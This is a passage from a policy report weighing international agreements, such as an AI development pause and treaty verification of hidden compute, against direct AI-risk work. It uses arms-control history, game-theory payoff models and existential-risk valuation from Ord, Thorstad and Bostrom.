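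American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it works. Teams of experts inspect and grade every plant, and INPO reveals the grades at private meetings of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. Poor grades can also raise a company's insurance costs. In the worst cases INPO can turn to the government regulator, which can close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

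The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO can't be responsible for the whole decline, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The statistical evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the statistical evidence that Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution. The details of cases like Peach Bottom partly make up for this weakness.

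### What separated success from failure

| Agreement | Could others detect cheating? | Cost of cheating or staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from air samples | Loss of trade | Near-total phase-out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Often | Sanctions, sometimes attack | Probably less proliferation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Very little | Huge secret Soviet programme |
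| Baruch Plan | Yes, as designed | Punishment without a veto | Never agreed |
| New START | Yes, until inspections stopped | The rival could rebuild too | Limits observed, then expired |
| Responsible Care (early years) | Rarely | Almost none | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| INPO | Yes | Embarrassment, insurance costs, the regulator | Fewer unplanned shutdowns |

In the agreements that changed behaviour, violations were likely to be detected and somebody was willing to respond to them. This fits the meta-analysis, which found that transparency and oversight had no detectable effect without penalties. The agreement itself doesn't have to specify the penalty. The NPT leaves punishment to its members, and New START relied on each side's fear that the other would rebuild its arsenal.

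Designers can't always add these features, though. Enriching uranium takes large and distinctive plants, but a germ-weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors would have found the convention harder to police than the NPT even with full access. Agreement is also easier when members have a substitute for what they give up. CFC producers had other products to sell, but Stalin saw no substitute for a bomb. And as the Baruch Plan shows, a government that expects to be punished under strong enforcement may refuse to sign.

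### Estimating p for a new treaty

Consider a proposed treaty in which five leading states would stop research on a new kind of weapon, with inspections but no agreed penalties. Seven comparable proposals are the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, New START, the Baruch Plan, the inspection system for the convention, the nuclear test ban and a successor to New START. Only the first three have come into force. A simple way to stop such a small sample from giving extreme answers is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

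(3 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 44%

This figure is probably too high, because people remember the proposals that came closest to success. Reducing it to 30% is a reasonable but rough correction.

Of the three that came into force, New START's limits held and the NPT probably worked, but the convention failed to stop the largest programme it banned. Two successes out of three give 60% under the same rule. If only countries that didn't want the bomb joined the NPT, one success remains and the figure falls to 40%. The meta-analysis found no measurable effect for security treaties, so 40% is the safer starting point.

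The next step is to adjust for the treaty's features. This is easiest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because multiplying odds never produces a probability above 100%. A 40% chance means odds of 0.67. States would have no substitute for the weapon. If that lowers the odds of the treaty working by a third, to 0.44, the probability of success is 31%.

Suppose negotiators add automatic trade penalties, which double the odds that the treaty works but halve the odds that all five states accept it.

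| | No agreed penalties | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement | 30% | 18% |
| Chance that it works, given agreement | 31% | 47% |
| p | 9% | 8% |

The penalties improve the treaty but make the whole attempt slightly less promising. The multipliers are judgements, and a different pair could easily reverse this result. Still, an estimate that raises the second probability because a treaty has strong enforcement should also account for how that enforcement affects the first.

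If a broad agreement that would cut every existential risk by 5% also had a 9% chance of succeeding, direct work on AI would match it by cutting AI risk by about 0.9%. With the 20% chance assumed earlier, that work would need to cut AI risk by 1.9%.

Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Two successes in three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 93% (a 95% interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand). Even that range is too narrow, because the cases aren't independent, since all three needed Washington and Moscow to cooperate. Survivorship also biases the sample in a way that no correction can fully remove. Historians can study the Baruch Plan because it was famous, but they can't study proposals that officials abandoned after a single meeting, and nobody could have recorded a failure that ended humanity.

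A funder could reasonably put the chance of agreement anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the chance that the agreement works from 20% to 70%. Then p, the chance that both happen, lies between 2% and 35%, and a research project would have to cut AI risk by between about 0.2% and 3.3% to match coordination. If the funder's best research project would cut AI risk by 5%, it is the better choice throughout that range, and the funder doesn't need to refine the estimate. If it would cut AI risk by 1%, the choice depends on p, which the historical record isn't enough to determine.

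## Whether an agreement would hold, and for how long

No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. Each party must gain more from the treaty than from the rivalry it replaces. The others must also detect cheating while they can still respond, and be willing to do so. Estimating how well a proposed treaty meets these conditions is a useful check on a probability that it will last based on a handful of past treaties.

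### What makes cheating worthwhile

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of competing labs to two rival countries that could pause AI development together. The table shows one country's payoff from each combination of choices.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

As with nuclear testing, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the countries choose only once and can't observe each other, both therefore advance, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back.

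Now suppose that they choose every year, see what the other did, and abandon the pause for good once either cheats. Let δ be the value a country places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. Keeping the agreement brings 2.5 every year, while cheating brings 3.2 this year and 1.0 in every later year. Keeping it pays if:

2.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.2 + δ × 1.0 / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A government would have to discount next year very heavily to cheat.

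Detection doesn't have to be certain either. If the rival discovers cheating in a given year with probability q, the agreement holds when:

q × 1.5 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.7

A country gains 0.7 from a year of successful cheating, but loses 1.5 in each later year if the pause collapses. A 5% yearly chance of discovery is enough to deter a patient country (δ = 0.9), while deterring an impatient one (δ = 0.5) takes a 47% chance.

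These thresholds assume that there will be later years in which to punish a cheat. A secret advance in AI might instead decide the rivalry, so that only discovery before it is complete would matter. A cheat then gets 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and 3.2 otherwise, and cheating doesn't pay if:

(1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

For an agreement to last, the chance of discovering cheating in time must be at least 32%. The rival must also prefer racing (worth 1.0) to waiting while the cheating country gets ahead (worth 0.6), or its threat to resume racing won't be credible. Even when every condition holds, each country will still race if it expects the other to, so the conditions make a lasting agreement possible but don't guarantee it.

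### When inspections help an enemy

A state can usually prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states sign so few arms treaties. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is that inspections would also reveal a state's military weaknesses. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

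In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. In each period the attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches a failed attempt with probability τ. Let S be the total value the agreement saves for both states, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be what the weapon would gain its owner, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the small discount for one period's delay, the agreement deters cheating if:

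[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

A state that cheats loses the reward for complying if monitoring catches it or if it succeeds, because everybody then sees the weapon. Suppose the reward (S) is worth 2, a successful weapon (G) is worth 10, and an attempt costs 0.2 (k). If an attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring must catch at least 33% of failed attempts to deter cheating. If the chance is 20%, it must catch at least 87.5%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

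Security also limits how much monitoring the inspected state can accept. If inspectors learn too much, the monitoring state may prefer to attack or build up its own forces rather than keep the deal. If the inspected state can safely allow monitoring that catches at most 60% of attempts to cheat, but deterrence requires catching 87.5%, no level of inspection is acceptable to both. Coe and Vaynman show that without this security problem, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

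| Weapons | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspectors might expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, through spies and the press | No inspections needed | Limits for over a decade |
| Aircraft and armies, same period | No | Low stocks and weak defences | No agreement |
| American and Soviet missiles in silos, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | No inspections needed | Limits |
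| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No, because launchers moved | Secrets of permitted missiles | Elimination, with restricted inspections |
| Iraqi weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No | Saddam Hussein's personal security | No lasting agreement |

Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at sites run by the security service that guarded Saddam and concealed weapons programmes. Saddam reasonably feared that inspections would endanger his regime, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would put the regime at risk. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war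 in 2003. This slightly overstates the case, because Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist permanent inspections.

Better technology can sometimes remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy, as it did with the 1987 missile treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. American officials later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mainly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

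Weapons are easiest to control if they are large, slow to build, unlike civilian goods and kept away from other secrets. A cap is also easier to monitor than a total ban, because one hidden warhead matters less when each side may keep a hundred. Big AI data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can serve customers or train a banned system, much as an interwar aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors would also see commercial and perhaps military secrets.

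### A pause that gets harder to keep

Gan's main result is that an AI pause may become harder to sustain even if both countries obey it. The follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the spread of the leader's methods, but this source disappears as the gap closes. The follower would therefore need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up if the leader stopped.

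During the pause, both countries stop research into more capable systems but keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. The time the leader has to respond is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

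Let m be the rate at which monitoring discovers a secret advance, in discoveries per month. The chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is 2.718. Raising that chance to 32% requires:

m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The shortest window in which affordable monitoring still deters cheating, called the critical window, is:

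0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to this level at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter it after that, but each country would have to spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth. The next table shows how the date shifts when one assumption changes.

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
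| Both countries do the leader's amount of safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | Never |

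Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same proportional reduction in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring easier to justify.

With monitoring at half the cost, the game stops applying 31.8 months into the proposed 36-month pause, because by then a party that cheated could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Reaching that limit therefore doesn't mean the agreement collapses.

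A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months from the start. That is too fast for a pause to hold at the normal cost of monitoring, but not at half the cost. If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, so a pause is possible only if a short lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a cheat needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but not at all if six months is enough.

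The risk depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. In the simulation, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause lowers this to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36. The leader could lower it to 29% by pausing alone for 12 months, but the follower would overtake a leader that paused for longer. Most of the agreement's advantage in this model therefore comes from the second and third years, when the agreement is hardest to sustain. These figures hold only if all danger ends when the first country finishes developing advanced AI. If the other country's project continues, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk.

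### How much weight the dates can bear

The payoffs come from assumed values. Each country values its survival at 1 and control of advanced AI at 4, and it expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. If both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

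The risks in the game are also much milder than those in the simulation. With the simulated risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than respond, so nothing deters cheating at first. The leader's threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain less by avoiding a race. They would abandon the pause almost immediately if monitoring had its normal cost, and after 5.3 months if it cost half as much.

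Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still finish developing advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to coerce its rival. The limit also depends on the assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. If that window shrinks too, the limit could fall to 12.4 months.

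Deterrence in the model is fairly weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for. The model's cost of monitoring also leaves out the risk of exposing military secrets, which is the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Gan solves the game separately at each review date, so it is unclear whether countries that expect the pause to fail in month 19 would still keep it in month 15.

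The direction of the result is more reliable than any of the dates. If computing power keeps growing, a secret project can use more of it and its rivals have less time to stop the project. Gan assumes this growth, but an agreement could limit it. A pause that also froze the supply of chips would keep the catch-up time constant in this model.

### Finding hidden AI projects

Gan uses a single cost to represent a monitoring system that nobody has built. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide monitoring into keeping known data centres within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden data centres. They expect inspectors to manage the first task, because inspectors could shut down any site whose activity they couldn't verify. Tracking new chips is feasible because very few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, produces nearly all the most advanced chips,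 and only three firms make the specialised memory those chips need.

Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring an agreement. Large computing sites are mostly detectable, but small ones look much like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to violate an agreement, so hidden sites can become smaller and harder to find. If this makes monitoring more expensive during a pause, the pause would be less durable than Gan's analysis suggests, because Gan assumes a fixed cost.

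A limit on chips alone wouldn't stop AI progress, because researchers would keep improving the algorithms that run on them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with a ban on such research. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

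| Mechanism | Readiness | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Ready | Needs an insider willing to come forward |
| Intelligence gathering | Ready | Small projects leave few physical traces |
| Automated review of AI companies' code | Existing tools need adapting | Inspectors must know that the tool sees all the code and isn't fooled |
| Monitoring what chips are doing | Needs substantial research | Covers only chips that inspectors know about |

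Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Automated code review could ease the conflict between transparency and security, since a tool could report violations without showing inspectors the code. A right to inspect is less useful if governments won't exercise it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

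Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance AI, which is few enough for governments to monitor. This advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher also warns that governments could use monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Deciding when an agreement ends

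A government that agrees to stop an activity also needs to know when it may resume. The treaties that Finke surveyed don't specify what would end the whole agreement, apart from fixed expiry dates. Their exit terms mostly deal with a single member that wants to leave.

Conditions for lifting limits on AI tend to be poor measures of safety when they are easy to verify. It is easy to verify that five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Requiring that researchers first make AI safe would be a better condition, but governments would disagree about whether they had succeeded. If lifting the limits depended on there being no AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

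Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions within that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. The withdrawal clause is there so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up, and Finke would leave it out if no outsider could.

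A short notice period protects members against outsiders but gives them less warning when another member plans to leave. Four months' notice would be enough in Gan's example, where restarting takes two months, because the remaining members could start preparing as soon as they received it. The proposed five-year term is a bigger problem because it is about three times as long as a pause remains supportable in Gan's baseline. A pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, limits on new chips or some other way to slow the loss of warning time.

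### What a planner needs to know

Before counting on an agreement, a planner should have at least rough answers to these questions:

- How likely is monitoring to discover a secret project within a year, including one at an undeclared site?
- How long would a cheat need to gain an advantage that the others couldn't reverse, and how fast is that time shrinking?
- How long would the others take to confirm a violation and respond, and would they still want to respond once they knew the risks?
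- Does every party gain enough to pay for the monitoring, after counting the secrets that it might expose?
- What would allow the parties to relax the limits, and how much warning must a departing member give?

Suppose a cheat would need nine months to gain a decisive lead and the others would need two months to respond. Monitoring then has seven months to find the project. If it has a 20% chance of discovering a project within a year, its chance within seven months is about 12%, well short of the 32% that Gan's payoffs require. To reach 32%, the yearly chance would have to be about 48%, or about 78% if growing computing power later cut the nine months to five.

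A planner who finds a gap this large should put the agreement's chance of working near the bottom of the 20% to 70% range, no matter how willing governments are to sign. Monitoring technology may then be a better use of the coordination budget than persuading more governments to join.

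## Timing, lasting effects and unknown risks

An agreement can't prevent a catastrophe if it comes into force afterward, even if every party would keep it. Most major treaties have taken years to go from first proposal to legal force.

| Agreement | First proposal or start of talks | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2009 | 2011 | Under 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1975 | Almost 7 years |
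| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1981 | 1988 | Almost 7 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1982 | 1989 | 7 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | Over 11 years |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1954 | Never | 72 years so far |

The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, so one could also say the Montreal Protocol took 15 years. New START was quick because American and Russian officials had an older treaty to adapt. Governments can also move fast after a scare. Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 and were still dragging on when the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers in 1962. The following summer, negotiators in Moscow settled a partial ban in under two weeks.

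Seven years is quick enough for some risks. An asteroid could strike in any century, and nuclear arsenals have existed for eight decades. But seven years may be too slow for AI. In 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). That left enough time for any of the five treaties that came into force. By July 2026, the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032, which left six years, enough time for only New START.

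An agreement can also give society more time to prepare for a risk. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 for this reason, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But states or firms would have to accept the delay before superintelligent systems arrived.

Direct work can be late too. NASA's overdue asteroid search probably won't be complete before the late 2030s.

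### State risks and step risks

How much benefit is lost by reaching an agreement late depends on how the danger arises. A state risk comes from being in a particular state, so it builds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and moving more slowly doesn't generally increase it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and suggests AI as perhaps the clearest step risk.

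If a state risk stays constant for a century, an agreement that takes effect after seven years misses the first 7% of it but can still reduce the rest. An agreement can reduce a step risk only if it takes effect before the step, in which case it can reduce the whole risk. If t is the average share of a risk that still lies ahead when the agreement takes effect, a planner should multiply each risk's contribution to c, the average cut, by that risk's t.

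Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 8 or 20 years. One of the five treaties would have met the first deadline, four the second and all five the third, so:

t = (1/5 + 4/5 + 5/5) / 3 = 2/3

This calculation leaves out the comprehensive test ban because p already includes the chance that states never agree. For the other risks, t is about 0.93. Before allowing for lateness, the break-even cut in AI risk was about 0.85% for an agreement with a 9% chance of cutting every risk by 5%. Allowing for lateness lowers it to about 0.7%, or below 0.5% if AI is certain to arrive in three years. Lateness would reduce the value of a treaty covering only AI by more, because that treaty wouldn't also reduce slower risks.

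The distinction also affects how long an agreement has to last. An agreement about a step risk can end once the step is safely over, while one about a state risk protects people only while it is in force.

Delaying a step may add risk. If safely built AI would end the other existential risks, as some of its advocates hope, each year of delay exposes humanity to those risks for another year. Ord's figures for everything except AI imply a risk of about 0.09% a year, or 1.3% over the 14 years to 2040. A delay until then would improve the odds of survival only if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 8.9%. If safe AI would leave the other risks unchanged, waiting doesn't add to them, and any reduction in AI risk improves the odds of survival.

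Man-made risks can also be state risks, so the forum entry seems too quick to infer that most existential risk comes from steps just because most of it is man-made. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, and engineered pandemics are partly one, because people must keep living with each dangerous technique after somebody discovers it. Even AI is partly a state risk, because in Gan's model a slower takeoff exposes the world to powerful systems for longer.

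### Which work to do early

Ord argued in 2014 that an hour of work on a risk is worth more when the danger is close, other things being equal, because people understand distant threats poorly. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the approach was wrong, or that the industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done now could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

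Other kinds of work are better done early. A field can change course more easily before it has trained its specialists. Skills learned early can be used for longer, and an hour of early recruitment might yield a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned serial depth, his term for work whose stages must be done in order, though he was less sure how much it mattered. He concluded that people should begin by building money, influence and supporters, and leave most research on particular risks for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject academic standing.

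Ord's conclusion depended on forecasts that put human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, which was then 25 to 35 years away. If it arrives in the early 2030s, there is much less reason to delay AI research, and a recruit who needs five years of training may be ready too late to help.

Coordination falls partly on each side of Ord's division. Treaties have a lot of serial depth, because states must agree on a text and ratify it before inspectors can start work, and hiring more diplomats speeds this up only a little. That is a reason to start early, but a text written decades in advance may ban the wrong thing. The safest early work on coordination is probably work that would be useful under many treaties, such as developing verification methods and establishing regular contact between officials of rival states.

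### What a lasting reduction is worth

So far the comparison has counted only this century's risk. An institution that outlives the century might keep reducing risk afterwards, and we can estimate how much that could add with a simple model. In one such model, from Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), reducing risk has large but not overwhelming value unless further assumptions hold.

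Let each century that humanity survives have value v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives:

v × (1 − r) / r

At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, the future is worth 5v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 10/12 to 11/12. Surviving is worth 6v, made up of v for this century and 5v for the future after it, so the total becomes 11/12 × 6v = 5.5v. The next table, calculated for this report, compares the constant-risk case with one in which risk drops to 1 in 1,000 per century after this century.

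| | Risk stays at 1 in 6 | Risk falls to 1 in 1,000 after this century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future with no action | 5v | 833v |
| Gain from halving this century's risk | 0.5v | 83v |
| Gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% | 0.1v | 17v |
| Gain from cutting every century's risk by 10% | 0.67v | 111v |

In both columns a permanent 10% cut is worth 6.7 times as much as one that lasts a century, but the extra value builds up much faster if risk stays high. In that case, an institution that lasted a thousand years would add 0.54v, more than five times as much as one that lasted a century. If risk falls, lasting a thousand years instead of a century would add less than 1v to the first century's 17v, because so little risk would be left to cut. The rest of the 111v from a permanent cut would take more than a hundred thousand years to build up.

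If a funder believed that an agreement would have permanent effects and research would not, they would need to multiply the break-even cut by about six, which would raise the 0.85% cut in AI risk to about 5.4%. But research can have lasting effects too. A published safety method or vaccine design needs no ratification or inspectors, and people can keep using it after the laboratory that produced it has closed.

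The largest numbers in the table depend on risk falling to 1 in 1,000. Ord calls a lasting state of low risk existential security, and an institution might do most of its good by making that state more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that risk will fall to 1 in 1,000 after this century and a 50% chance that it will stay at 1 in 6. Halving this century's risk would then be worth about 42v. Raising the chance that risk falls from 50% to 60% would be worth 83v, about twice as much, even though it would not reduce this century's risk.

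Work on one risk can't bring about existential security while the others remain. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a 1 in 6 risk per century, permanently eliminating the AI risk would still leave a risk of 1 in 15 per century, and the future would be worth only 14v. To do much better, humanity would have to reduce every large risk and keep it low, including risks from technologies not yet invented. This is probably the best argument for broad coordination, provided that coordination can produce such a lasting change.

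### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same model in *High risk, low reward* to argue that longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, overvalue reducing existential risk. If risk is the same in every century, halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth more when risk is low. So people who think the world is very dangerous should often value safety work less than optimists do, because even if humanity survives this century, it will probably perish soon afterwards.

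Pessimists can escape this result if the danger is temporary, but Thorstad shows that it must also be short. He imagines someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend and can expect a long life afterwards. That person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted a year instead, almost nothing would help, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left. In the table above, halving this century's risk is worth 83v when the danger ends after one century. That value would fall to about 17v if the danger lasted ten centuries, and to about 3v if it lasted twenty.

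Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so soon. One argument for expecting a fall is that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. He replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave safety to one another. He also doubts that greater global unity would be enough. A country with 5% of the world's people would count at most twenty times as many lives if it cared about everyone, and he thinks risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

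The point about unity is incomplete, because in the race models a common rule lowers risk without making anybody care more about other people. Thorstad also sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. He says a paper is too short to deal with it, but this is a large omission because AI makes up half of Ord's total risk estimate.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the criticism to published estimates. He thinks they tend to credit present action with reducing risk in all future centuries, ignore other dangers and assume implausibly large future populations. One estimate, on the most favourable assumptions about biological risk, was that a $250 billion programme to cut that risk by 1% in every century would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a total existential risk of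 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme cuts biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000.

These corrections matter most to someone choosing between work on existential risk and work on a problem like malaria. They lower the value of both coordination and direct work, so they don't settle which of those is better, but they show that a claim about permanent effects needs separate evidence. Thorstad describes lasting safety as a problem of coordination between generations. Suppose humanity wants an average risk of one in a million per generation, and the present generation runs a risk of 1 in 10. About 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to that level. Generations also can't enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate, as states can with a treaty, because nobody alive today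 can punish people in the year 2300.

### How long institutions last

Treaties that limit weapons give a rough idea of how long a new agreement might last. Among well-known treaties that have ended, the Washington naval treaty lasted 13 years, New START 15, the American and Soviet treaty on missile defences 30, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles 31. The Antarctic Treaty is still in force after 65 years, as are the Outer Space Treaty after 59, the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 56 and the Biological Weapons Convention after 51.

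Together they have run for 320 years with four endings, or one for every 80 years of operation. At that rate, a new agreement has a little under a 30% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. On average, it would be in force for 57% of this century. An institution that cuts risk by 10% while it lasts would then add about 9.5v in the right-hand column of the table, instead of 17v.

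Eight treaties chosen because they are famous can't support a precise survival rate. The four that ended were limits agreed by two to five powers, while the four that survive have many members. Broad membership may help a treaty last, although the evidence on past treaties suggested that smaller groups negotiate more effective ones. A treaty can also survive without succeeding, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows.

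Some international bodies have lasted much longer. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine dates from 1815 and still sets rules for shipping on the river. But its members benefit from it every day. A body that guards against a rare catastrophe may have no visible results for decades, which would give governments looking for savings a reason to cut its funding.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that extinction is unusual because its effects are certain to last, while most other attempts to shape the distant future depend on speculative chains of cause and effect. They accept that better institutions would presumably reduce risk from new technology, but find it unclear by how much. A cautious planner might therefore count only the benefits an institution brings in its first few decades and treat any later ones as a bonus.

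### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People can work on a particular risk only after someone has identified it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

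Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes or solve coordination problems among themselves, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Much of the devastation covered by this definition would therefore fall short of an existential catastrophe.

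| Type | Bostrom's illustration | Source of the danger | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states gain from a destructive act | Strong global governance |
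| 2b | Carbon emissions that warm the planet by 15–20°C | Vast numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global governance and domestic enforcement |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | The technology has a hidden flaw | More caution before the first attempt |

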